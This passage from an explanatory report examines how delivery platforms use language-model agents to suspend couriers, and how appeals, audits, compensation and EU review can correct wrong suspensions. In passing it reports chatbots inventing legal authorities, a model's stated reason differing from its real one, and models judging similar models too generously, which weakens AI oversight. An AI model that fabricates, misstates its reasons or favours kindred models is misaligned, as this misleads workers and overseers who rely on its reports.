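Removing the location lowers the rate by six points, which could easily be chance. With 50 runs per file, the true effect might be anything from a 4-point rise to a 16-point fall. Removing the old complaints lowers the rate by 72 points, far more than chance could explain. The notice therefore cites a fact that made little or no difference and omits the old complaints, which had the largest effect.

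Even if the courier disproved the location mismatch and the platform deleted it, the agent would still recommend suspension nine times out of ten. Under rule 4.2, the old complaints shouldn't count because they are more than fourteen days old.

Before relying on this result, the platform should run three controls. The first is to remove two irrelevant documents, such as old insurance reminders. The agent should still recommend suspension about 48 times, and if the number falls sharply, it may be reacting to the length or layout of the file. The second is to remove the three recent complaints, which should eliminate most suspensions. If it doesn't, the agent is hardly responding to the accusation. The third is to remove the location and the old complaints together, because removing only one may have little effect if the other is enough to prompt a suspension.

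Repeated runs also show how unstable the recommendation is. On the full file, the agent would have let the courier keep working in 2 of 50 runs. If p is the share of runs that recommend suspension, the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), which is about 8% for the full file and 36% for the file without the old complaints. As in the argument about equally good models, a randomly chosen run on the full file has at least a 4% chance of being wrong, whichever answer is correct. If the runs had split 30 to 20, that minimum would be 40%, and the platform should leave the decision to a person who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation.

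Some systems change their answers on a rerun far more often than others, so a platform has to measure how often its own does. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five models designed to make choices. Four models gave the same answers both times, and the fifth did for 96% of the questions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of a language model's individual verdicts changed when researchers ran it again. That model was comparing two closely matched systems, so many of its verdicts were probably near ties, as many contested suspensions may be.

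Using a fixed rule to derive the verdict from a model's findings makes outcomes only somewhat more stable. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model assessed 50 requests for access to computer systems, 20 times each. When the model gave the verdict itself, all 20 verdicts matched for 32% of requests. When a fixed rule derived the verdict, all 20 matched for 42%. The findings were identical every time for only 6% of requests. A courier might therefore get the same outcome from two runs but for different reasons, so the platform should rerun the assessment and compare the findings as well as the final result.

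The courier's choice of words can also change the result. In Priest's experiment, two versions of the same complaint in different styles led to different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. Much of this variation was arbitrary and no group consistently lost out, so an audit that only compared average results between groups would have missed it. Decisions still differed in rewrites where neither checking model had found a significant change of fact. A platform can test for this by paraphrasing the courier's reply several times, checking that the facts are still the same, and comparing the decisions.

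A model can make the same recommendation in every run and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes from a table of statistical results, and they often gave nearly the same answer every time, but it differed from the correct one. An agent that never receives the back-gate message might recommend suspending the courier in all 50 runs.

Before the test starts, the platform should decide how many runs it will do, and it should store all of them in the decision record. Otherwise it could keep repeating the test until the reason it prefers appears to pass.

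## Reviewing an appeal and correcting a wrong decision

A suspended courier who receives a good notice knows to address the three disputed orders, the 350-metre distance and rule 4.2. The courier's best evidence is the customer's message about the back gate. Whether the account reopens then depends on how the platform reviews the appeal, and it can carry out most of the steps in more than one way.

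Most of the evidence about appeals comes from US ride-hailing, where staff, document checks and older software made the decisions. The published outcome figures don't show whether a language model played any part.

### Filing the appeal and seeing the evidence

Uber and Lyft drivers say they have to appeal through an app, according to B98.5 FM's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). An app is cheap to run and records what each side sent, but an organiser in Oregon says using one is particularly hard for drivers who speak English as a second language. Lyft says it also phones drivers during an investigation.

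In Washington State, the Drivers Union runs the driver resource centre, which accepts appeals by phone, email or web form, or in person. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre's staff interview drivers, often in the driver's own language. Companies must include the centre's contact details in every deactivation notice, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

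Some systems accept appeals only after a worker has lost access for a minimum period. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that Uber drivers in Washington can appeal after three days without access. The wait filters out problems that soon resolve themselves, such as a slow document check. But a courier who normally earns €420 a week would lose €180 over three days without work.

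The courier should see the evidence before having to respond to it. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* describes a 2025 survey of deactivated New York drivers. Among those who lost their accounts over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said the company never told them when the incidents happened. In Washington, Uber has two weeks to answer a driver's request for information. The EU directive gives platforms only two weeks for the whole review, so a platform there would do better to attach the evidence to the notice.

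A complete lockout can also cut workers off from their own evidence. Rao and colleagues report that some drivers couldn't open their earnings records after a deactivation. The courier might also be unable to open the chat with the back-gate message. A platform can avoid this by blocking new orders while leaving old messages and pay records readable.

### The worker's account, in writing or in person

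A written appeal gives the courier time to find documents, and a translator can help with it. In a conversation, the reviewer can ask about something the courier didn't think to mention, such as which entrance the customer used. The Drivers Union's interviews last up to an hour, and staff collect screenshots during them.

A written appeal is enough for the order on 14 May, because one message shows where the customer wanted the meal delivered. If the dispute were about what two people said on a doorstep, the courier should be able to speak to the reviewer. A platform could use written appeals by default and offer a call whenever the result depends on whom the reviewer believes.

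Platforms can also offer formal hearings. Uber (2020) announced a review panel for New York drivers, with the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles private disputes, running the hearings. Lyft objects to making passengers testify, because crime victims would have to relive what happened or risk the driver being reinstated. A reviewer can reduce this problem by interviewing the passenger separately.

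### Preparing an appeal with ChatGPT

Some workers now use chatbots to prepare their appeals. Tech Times UK's *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (2026) summarises Business Insider's interviews with two of them. An Uber driver in Tennessee used chatbots to write a letter that cited his contract and requested arbitration. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he sent it to Uber's chief executive as well as through the usual channels, and about a week later he could drive again. An Instacart shopper used ChatGPT to organise evidence about a disputed delivery route and estimate his lost pay, but his case was still open.

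Nobody knows whether the letter caused Uber to reopen the driver's account. Still, a chatbot can help with tasks that many workers find difficult and can't pay a lawyer to do. The courier could give it the notice, rule 4.2 and the chat, and ask which document contradicts which statement. The chatbot could also put events in order, and translate and shorten the reply.

Legal arguments are riskier, because chatbots sometimes invent them. Suppose the courier's letter demands the account back under a "48-hour reinstatement right" that doesn't exist in EU law. The platform can reject that demand in one sentence and may pay less attention to the back-gate message. An arbitrator who discovers the invention may also doubt the courier's account of the deliveries. In the US case Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that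 ChatGPT had made up. A courier is unlikely to be fined for a letter to a platform, but citing an invented law could still weaken a good case.

A chatbot can also turn a careless statement into a confident one. Terms.Law's *Before You Send That ChatGPT Demand Letter* (2025) gives the example of someone who claims to have complained "multiple times"; ChatGPT repeats the claim but can't check their emails. Current chatbots can search for laws and read uploaded files, but they can't check a file the courier forgot to upload. The courier should therefore open every cited law or contract clause, confirm that it supports the argument, and delete any claim about the deliveries that goes beyond what they remember or can document.

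### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the reviewer can't tell what happened. It hardly matters for the order on 14 May, but for the other two orders the courier has only memory as evidence and the platform has only the customers' reports. The courier therefore loses on both if required to prove that the meals arrived, but wins on both if the platform has to prove that the courier kept them.

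The platform can control what evidence exists by requiring a photograph or a handover code for each delivery. It can still argue that it can't force customers to give evidence, and that a customer who has already received a refund may stop answering questions. But the courier can't force them either, and would have to prove that a theft didn't happen.

In Washington, if Uber and a driver can't settle within 30 days, Uber must show just cause before a third party, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right for any permanent deactivation. A platform could reasonably impose a short suspension on weaker evidence, provided it compensates the worker if the accusation fails.

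### Work and pay during the review

At €60 a day, the courier loses €840 in earnings during a two-week review, and many reviews take much longer. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports a median suspension of 111 days among Seattle ride-hailing drivers who eventually regained access. A suspension that long would cost the courier €6,660.

The platform could let the courier keep working until it decides the appeal. If the courier was stealing and kept three more €20 meals, the platform would refund €60, far less than an innocent courier would lose if suspended. Handover codes would reduce that risk.

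Another option is to block the account but keep paying the courier their average earnings. This protects customers and gives the platform a reason to decide quickly, although some workers who did steal would be paid for not working. Blocking the account without pay and compensating workers who win their appeals is cheaper for the platform, but workers who can't cover the rent may give up before they win.

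When a driver is credibly accused of violence, however, a platform is justified in blocking them immediately, before anyone knows whether the report is true, because a refund can't undo a second assault. This makes a quick appeal more important, yet drivers often can't appeal in these cases. GeekWire reports that Uber drivers in Washington can't appeal deactivations for sexual harassment, assault, discrimination, driving under the influence or fraud. Uber's New York panel also excluded "zero tolerance violations". Because Washington's list includes fraud, an Uber driver there who faced an accusation like the courier's couldn't appeal under the agreement.

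Serious accusations against drivers can be wrong. Anwar Abdella, a Seattle driver, told Yoon-Hendricks that two drunk passengers attacked him after one vomited in his car. The police found that he was not at fault, but Uber kept him off the app from September 2022 until August 2023. About 44% of the cases at Seattle's former resolution centre concerned passenger or vehicle safety, so outside bodies can evidently handle such disputes. The companies can argue that a panel might return a dangerous driver to the road, so a better rule would block the driver at once, continue some pay, and review safety cases first.

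### A new reviewer and a fresh look

The person who approved the suspension shouldn't decide the appeal, because granting it would mean finding that they had made a mistake. Lyft says a different member of its safety team reviews the evidence. An outside panel is more independent but slower and more expensive, so a platform could have a colleague decide first and let workers who lose appeal to the panel.

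A new reviewer can easily repeat the original mistake. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports that Uber twice rejected a Chicago driver's temporary licence as fake. She appealed and lost. Days after a television station asked about the case, Uber reopened her account and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned in three months. Support staff had told her that an AI system flagged the licence, but Uber said that a human had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". She had downloaded the licence from the Illinois Secretary of State's website, and Uber could have prevented the mistake by asking that office whether the licence was real.

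A fresh look means the reviewer decides what happened, not whether the first decision was reasonable. Suspending the courier was arguably reasonable given the original file, which showed three complaints and a 350-metre mismatch. A reviewer who asked only whether it was reasonable could accept the back-gate message as genuine and still uphold the suspension. Deferring to an earlier decision saves time and makes sense when the first decision-maker has already heard both sides, but here nobody had heard the courier. Tests of whether a person really made the first decision, such as time per case and planted errors, are just as useful for appeals.

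### What a language model may do in the review

A language model can do much of the preparation. It can put urgent appeals at the top of the queue, translate the courier's reply and arrange the messages and location records in order. It can also look for missing evidence. For example, it might find that the file contains no chat for 14 May, even though rule 4.2 depends on where the customer wanted the meal. If the platform had run this check before the suspension, the courier might not have needed to appeal.

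A language model that sorts appeals should change only the order in which people read them, and the reviewer still needs the original documents. The model should not be able to label an appeal "no new evidence" and close it, because it would then be deciding the appeal.

Asking the same agent to confirm its own recommendation isn't a review, because it would read the same file with the same weaknesses and its second answer would add almost no new information. In the previous section's invented test of the courier's file, the agent recommended suspension in 48 of 50 runs. If the platform ran it once more on that file and called this an appeal, the courier would lose 96% of the time, guilty or not.

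Using a different model helps a little, since models can reach different conclusions from the same facts, as they did in the Andon Labs test. But two models can also agree because neither has the back-gate message. If the courier sends a screenshot and the original agent then changes its recommendation, that change is useful information, but the reviewer should still read the message and decide.

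### An answer to each point

The EU directive requires a precise and substantiated written reply. The easiest way to meet this standard is to list each of the worker's points and answer it separately, as in this invented reply to the courier.

| The courier's point | The platform's answer |
|---|---|
| On 14 May the customer asked for the meal at the back gate. | We accept this. The customer's message confirms it, and your phone was close to the gate. Rule 4.2 did not apply, and we have reopened your account. |
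| The meals on 3 and 9 May also arrived. | We can't establish what happened. We have marked both reports as disputed and will not treat them as proof of theft. |
| Three complaints in a fortnight are a poor test of fraud. | The reviewer can't change the rule. We have sent your objection to the team responsible and will send you its answer by 30 June. |
| I lost income during the suspension. | We will pay your lost earnings. The calculation is attached. |

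The second answer gives the courier less than they wanted, but it accurately describes the evidence. A generic reply such as "we have considered your comments" would have hidden that the platform never resolved those two orders. If the platform rejects a point, it should name the evidence it relied on, so that the courier can take the dispute to an outside body or a court without starting again.

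### Correcting the account, the data and the software

After reopening the account, the platform should restore any priority access to shifts that the courier had before the suspension and reverse any fall in ratings or acceptance rate that the mistake caused. It should also correct the fraud label, because engineers may use past cases to train the next fraud score. If the courier's file stays in the training data as "fraud", the new score may flag other couriers for delivering to back gates.

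A correction should go to everyone who received the accusation. NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* explains that when one ride-hailing company deactivates a driver in Chicago, the city suspends the driver's licence to work for any of them. Ceresa Cohran lost her Uber account after a passenger accused her of spitting, which she denies. Lyft deactivated her two weeks after she switched to its app, and wrote that it had no information about the incident. She can drive for Uber again after a settlement, but her lawsuit against Lyft and the city continued. Reopening one account may not be enough to let a driver work in a system like this.

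The platform must also fix the cause of the error. In the courier's case, the software measured the distance from the street address, so engineers should change it to measure from the place the customer requested. They should then search earlier suspensions for the same error and contact the affected couriers, including those who never appealed. The EU directive requires platforms to take steps to prevent similar decisions, but other laws may offer little help. Until the end of May 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards can enforce only certain procedural requirements of the city's deactivation law.

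### Calculating lost earnings with FareShare

To compensate the courier, the platform needs an estimate of what the courier would have earned. Seattle's former rules for ride-hailing drivers used average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. The Drivers Union still uses this method, dividing the driver's total earnings in those weeks by 84 days and multiplying the result by the number of days without access.

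Suppose the courier earned €5,040 in those 12 weeks, which is €60 a day or €420 a week, and the platform took five weeks to reopen the account. Working also has costs, such as bicycle repairs and battery charging. If the courier saved 20% of earnings by not working, the calculation is:

€420 × 5 = €2,100

€2,100 × 20% = €420

€2,100 − €420 = €1,680

The 20% deduction should include only costs that stopped, so it should exclude a bicycle lease that the courier kept paying. Rao and colleagues mention no deduction for saved costs when they describe the Washington formula, so that formula would give €2,100. It also adds 12% interest, which would come to about €17 for each month that the platform delays payment if charged as simple annual interest on €1,680.

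A 12-week average can be unfair to someone who was recently ill or on holiday. If the courier had earned €420 a week for nine weeks and nothing for three, the average would fall to €45 a day and the five-week total to €1,575 before costs. The platform could leave unusual absences out of the average. Another method is a fixed daily amount, like the Ksh 6,000 in Mbugua's Kenyan award, which was quashed. Seattle's rules set $200 a day when the company failed to provide earnings records, so it couldn't avoid paying by withholding them.

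Rao and colleagues built FareShare, a tool that automates the calculation of lost earnings for the Drivers Union. A driver signs in to Uber or Lyft through the tool, and an outside service copies the trip and pay records. The union's lawyer enters the deactivation date, and the software calculates the lost earnings with interest and produces a report for negotiations or arbitration. It does not assess whether the deactivation was justified.

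The researchers studied the tool's use for three months from the end of December 2024. The time needed to collect a driver's earnings data fell from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time to prepare a report fell from two or three hours to about two minutes, although the records could take up to a day to arrive. Some of the earlier times were staff estimates. Data failed to transfer from 35 of the 178 linked accounts, mostly Uber accounts. The tool also triggered Uber warnings about a login from Chicago, which frightened some drivers.

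Staff kept collecting screenshots as a backup. Lawyers found other uses for the records, and in one case used location coordinates to confirm a trip the company had left out. The evaluation didn't measure whether drivers won more cases or more money, and only two lawyers rated how easy the tool was to use.

### How often appeals succeed

The best-known success rate for appeals comes from Seattle. In *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) analysed about 1,400 cases from the city's resolution centre between July 2021 and January 2023. Yoon-Hendricks reports that about 80% of drivers with the union's help regained access. Rao and colleagues cite this as evidence that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal in Washington State, but the figure covers only Seattle drivers who had that help. Lyft objected that the study ignored other ways to request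 a review.

More than half of the Seattle cases also concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy instead of an original. A driver who regained access by uploading a new licence would count towards the 80%, even if the suspension had been correct. That is successful recourse, but it doesn't show that the platform made a mistake.

The New York survey suggests the opposite. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigns for stronger protection, collected 341 responses from deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed them. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. Drivers who had already returned to work probably had less reason to respond, so the true success rate may be higher.

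*New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) quotes Lyft as saying that the survey "isn't grounded in reality". Uber replied that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of their appeals succeeded. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, claimed that it had helped more than 4,000 drivers regain access in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber couldn't confirm the 4,000, according to Wishnia, and a Guild spokesperson said drivers often lose access over late inspections or missing paperwork, which they can fix.

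Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023, using a non-random sample. Forty had been deactivated, and nearly half of them (fewer than 20 people) said they were later cleared, according to Human Rights Watch's *platform economy runs inequality and sidesteps labor rights* (2025). The published counts don't show how many had appealed. Simet and Bacciarelli attribute these deactivations to an algorithm, but workers usually can't tell whether software or a person made the decision.

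The largest numbers come from Chicago, where fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 deactivated drivers returned, according to *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). B98.5 FM's reprint gives a figure of about 3.5% for January 2019 to July 2026. This figure includes drivers who never appealed, so it doesn't measure how often appeals succeed. For example, if 44 of every 1,000 deactivated drivers appealed and 35 won, 3.5% of deactivated drivers would return, but about 80% of appeals would succeed.

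The Chicago data also includes the reason for each deactivation. Allegedly fraudulent documents or information accounted for just under 20% of cases in 2024 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026, Knowles and Green report. But the city doesn't record which decisions were correct, so the increase could mean that companies are catching more forgeries or rejecting more genuine documents.

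## Handling appeals by the thousand

The figures from Seattle, New York and Chicago are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how many suspensions were wrong. A hypothetical month in which that number is known makes it easier to see how appeals relate to mistakes.

Most of the evidence on real mass appeals comes from social media, where older software, language models and people all make decisions. The studies of repeated errors do test language models, but on exams, forecasts and CVs rather than suspensions.

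### One invented month

Suppose a delivery platform suspends 5,000 couriers in a month, and 500 of them did nothing wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 30% of the wrongly suspended couriers and 10% of the rightly suspended ones appeal, the platform receives 150 + 450 = 600 appeals. Reviewers who never make a mistake would reverse 150 of those suspensions, a reversal rate of 25%. The other 350 innocent couriers don't appeal and stay suspended.

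If a reviewer works 150 hours a month and spends 45 minutes on each appeal, the 600 appeals take 450 hours and require 3 reviewers. Having a person review all 5,000 cases before suspension, at 30 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours and require about 17 reviewers.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong suspensions left standing | Reviewers for appeals |
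|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 25% | 350 | 3 |
| Only 5% of suspensions are wrong | 550 | 14% | 175 | 3 |
| Only 10% of innocent couriers appeal | 500 | 10% | 450 | 3 |
| 60% of innocent couriers appeal | 750 | 40% | 200 | 4 |
| 40% of rightly suspended couriers appeal | 1,950 | 8% | 350 | 10 |
| Reviewers miss 4 in 10 wrong suspensions | 600 | 15% | 410 | 3 |
| An appeal takes 90 minutes | 600 | 25% | 350 | 6 |

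The outcome for innocent couriers depends mainly on the error rate and how willing they are to appeal. The number of staff needed depends mainly on how many rightly suspended couriers appeal and how long each case takes.

The reversal rate is a poor measure of how often a platform makes mistakes and of how well its appeals process corrects them. If a platform halves its mistakes, the rate falls to 14%. If it instead hides the appeal button so that only 10% of innocent couriers find it, the rate falls to 10%, which looks even better, although 100 more innocent couriers stay suspended.

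If each reviewer costs the platform €4,000 a month, a team of seventeen costs €68,000, or about €14 per case, compared with €12,000 for a team of three. A wrongly suspended courier loses €840 in earnings over two weeks, so the larger team saves couriers more than it costs if it stops at least 81 of the 500 wrong suspensions, or 16%. The team in the earlier planted-error example, which caught 15%, would fall just short. A team that caught half would save couriers €210,000. But unless the platform has to compensate couriers, it pays for the reviewers while the couriers get the savings, which is a good reason for the EU directive to require a human decision instead of leaving that choice to the platform.

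Forty-five minutes is only an average, and appeals that deserve to succeed probably take longer. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), which tests language models on e-commerce appeals, examined 27 cases. Those that ended in a reversal took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, compared with 2.00 for the rest. The sample is tiny, but a strict time limit per appeal may cut short the cases in which the platform was wrong.

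### Auditing the suspensions nobody appealed

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, argues that appeals give a bad estimate of how many errors a system makes, because the people who appeal aren't typical, but a useful lower bound. In the invented month, the 150 reversals mean that at least 3% of the 5,000 suspensions were wrong, provided reviewers reversed them because they were wrong and not as a favour. This minimum holds however unusual the couriers who appealed were, but it doesn't show that the true figure is 10%.

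To find that out, the platform has to look at the 4,400 suspensions that nobody challenged. Suppose it picks 400 of them at random and investigates each as if the courier had appealed. It should find about 32 wrong, or 8%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

So between about 230 and 470 of the 4,400 were probably wrong. Adding the midpoint of that range, 350, to the 150 reversals gives roughly 500, which is the true number. At 45 minutes a case, the audit takes 300 hours, enough work for two more reviewers. A platform that can't afford this every month could audit 100 cases a month and pool the results. One month's sample would have a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, but four months' samples would be as precise as the larger one.

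The stored file may lack evidence such as the back-gate message, so the auditor has to contact the courier too. The platform should report couriers who don't answer as unresolved instead of counting them as correctly suspended. It should also reopen the 32 accounts.

Two measures of the same moderation system can differ widely. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated moderation decisions as correct in later checks. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's blog analysis of official EU data, reports that TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025. Both figures could be correct if, for example, 2,400 of 100,000 removals were wrong, 30% of the users affected by those errors complained, and 840 of the other 97,600 users also complained. Reversing the 720 justified complaints would then give a reversal rate of 46.2%. A platform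 could quote whichever number suits it, so it should have to publish both and explain how it chose the cases it checked.

### One mistake applied to everyone

When the same software handles every case, one fault can produce many wrong suspensions. Suppose 120 of the 500 suspensions happened because the software measured distance from the street address, as in the invented courier's case. If 30% of these 120 couriers appeal, the platform fixes 36 cases one by one and leaves the other 84 couriers wrongly suspended.

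This kind of mistake is also easier to correct all at once. When one appeal succeeds, the platform should search its decision records for every suspension with the same reason, rule and model version. Suppose the search finds 300 suspensions under rule 4.2 that relied on distance. At ten minutes each, checking the chats for a different drop-off point takes 50 hours, a third of one reviewer's working month. If 120 chats mention one, those couriers all get their accounts back, including those who never appealed.

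The search can be too narrow. The address fault was in ordinary software, not the model, so suspensions recommended by earlier model versions had it too. And because a model's stated reason isn't always its real one, the platform should also search for cases with the same information missing from the file, such as every case in which the agent never received the chat. It could pause the affected suspensions while it checks, unless they also involve an accusation of violence.

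A second model may miss such mistakes because models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together.

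It makes little difference to a courier why the second model repeats the first one's mistake. Some of this agreement may arise simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that hard questions can make two models fail together even if they haven't influenced each other or learned from the same sources.

Models also tend to be generous when judging models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the test (51% against 41%). A platform that has one model check another from the same developer should expect similar favouritism.

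Models can also share a weakness that mainly affects one group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight systems, four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation, on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. All eight failed most often on language reclaimed within Black communities. If a platform's agent misread couriers' messages in this way, switching to another model might not help them.

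A worker can face the same problem at several companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the CVs, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor fit. But an applicant whom the models misjudge could get no interviews at all, and a courier might be rejected in the same way if several delivery platforms screened accounts with similar models.

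### When the model changes before the appeal

Suppose the platform suspends the courier on 14 May using version A of a model, switches to version B on 1 June and reviews the appeal on 3 June. Version B might recommend no penalty on the same file. That is a good reason for a person to look closely, though it doesn't prove version A was wrong. Or version B might recommend suspension for a reason version A never gave. The platform shouldn't quietly replace the original reason with the new one, because the courier has prepared an answer to the original. It should decide the appeal on the original accusation, under the rule in force on 14 May, and send a new notice if it wants to make a new accusation.

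Couriers who didn't appeal also deserve to benefit from an improved model. Before switching from version A to version B, the platform can run B on last month's 5,000 suspensions. If B would not have suspended 200 of those couriers, a person can review their cases in about 100 hours. The platform should also run B on a sample of couriers whom A cleared, to check whether B is harsher on some of them.

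Sometimes a developer changes a model without telling its customers. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a research tool that tracks which content models refuse to handle and detects unannounced policy shifts. A platform could do something similar by running the same few hundred old cases through the model every day and investigating any change in the share of suspensions that is larger than chance would explain.

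### Floods of machine-written appeals

Chatbots make it easy for everyone to appeal, including couriers who did keep the food. If 40% of the rightly suspended couriers appealed, the invented platform would need 10 reviewers instead of 3. But only suspended couriers have anything to appeal, so with one appeal per suspension, the platform could receive at most 5,000 a month, enough work for 25 reviewers. It can keep to that limit by accepting a further appeal only when it contains new evidence.

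The platform can also have workers state on the appeal form which fact in the notice is wrong and what evidence shows this. A long letter then takes little more time to process than a short one. The platform shouldn't reject an appeal because a chatbot wrote it, since honest workers use chatbots too. It also shouldn't discard near-identical letters as spam. If 200 couriers all write that the customer chose a different entrance, they may have copied a template from the internet, or the platform may have made the same mistake in each case.

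Online platforms in the EU may suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions by very large platforms in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them at YouTube. The data doesn't show how many of those complaints a machine wrote. Such a penalty would be much too harsh for couriers, because a courier who can no longer appeal could lose their income to the next false report.

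### Mass appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs social networks, marketplaces and other online services, has created the largest existing system of mass appeals. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, users can complain to the platform free of charge. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified under the Act. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

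The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for platforms' own reviews, and Maynard covers the second half of 2025. The most detailed figures on outside review come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and other services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, and its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers the year to September.

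| Who reviewed, and when | Number of cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, from the start of the Act to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms, July to December 2025 | 45.3 million with a published outcome | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies, July to December 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 received | 74% of those in which it saw the content |
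| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions to March 2026 | Over 14,000 requests, fewer than 150 decided on the content | 35% of those decided on the content |

Users brought only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The 85.5% figure may also make the platforms look worse than they are. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, and 72% of its decisions in the year to March were defaults. About 88% of all its decisions went against the platform, compared with 59% of those in which it saw the content.

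Winning by default may not achieve much. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in nearly 90% of cases TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights, an outside body in Berlin, had recommended. Meta's platforms did so in around 13%. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published in November 2026, also concludes that the system works, though it depends on platforms' cooperation.

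Later that month, Meta made legally binding commitments to simplify complaints on Facebook and Instagram within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Several parts of this system would suit platform work. Users learn that they can go to an outside body at little or no cost, and platforms have to report outcomes in a standard format. Early correction also looks useful. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform before examining a case, and Eder and colleagues report that platforms reversed their decisions at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases. Default decisions would be even more valuable if they were binding, because a platform that refused to hand over a courier's file would then have to reopen the account.

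Other parts don't carry over to platform work. A reviewer can often judge a post by reading it, but whether a courier delivered a meal depends on events outside the file. Speed also matters more for couriers. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would cost the hypothetical courier €3,900. Suspended social media users are the most similar to the courier, but they have had the most difficulty getting their cases examined because platforms often couldn't or wouldn't supply the content.

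The invented delivery platform has far fewer appeals to review than TikTok, which favours its workers. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts its moderation staff for the region at 3,738 in the first half of 2026, up 64 from the previous half-year. At 150 hours a month each, the 3,674 staff in the earlier period would have had about 13 minutes per complaint if they had done nothing else. Giving each complaint 45 minutes would take nearly 13,000 people. The delivery platform needs only 3, so it can't cite TikTok's volume to justify a hurried review.

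### Whether a model should decide the first appeal

The best argument for automated first-level review is speed. If a model can read the back-gate message and reopen the account within an hour, the courier loses almost nothing, instead of two weeks' earnings. A model also doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and running it on 600 appeals would probably cost far less than three salaries.

Supporters also point to consistency. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three people and three models grade legal reasoning. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, scoring 0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So two couriers with the same evidence might be more likely to get the same answer from models than from people.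 However, each model's grades matched the people's shared view only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, so the models were not reliable substitutes for human judgment.

Evidence from content moderation also counts against leaving models to work alone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested older classifiers and GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. Fully automated moderation would either have removed a lot of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. A simulation in which AI chose what people should review produced better results. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5.1, but appeals are harder than ordinary cases because somebody has disputed the first decision in every one. If a similar model made that decision, the model reviewing the appeal is a poor judge of the objection because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

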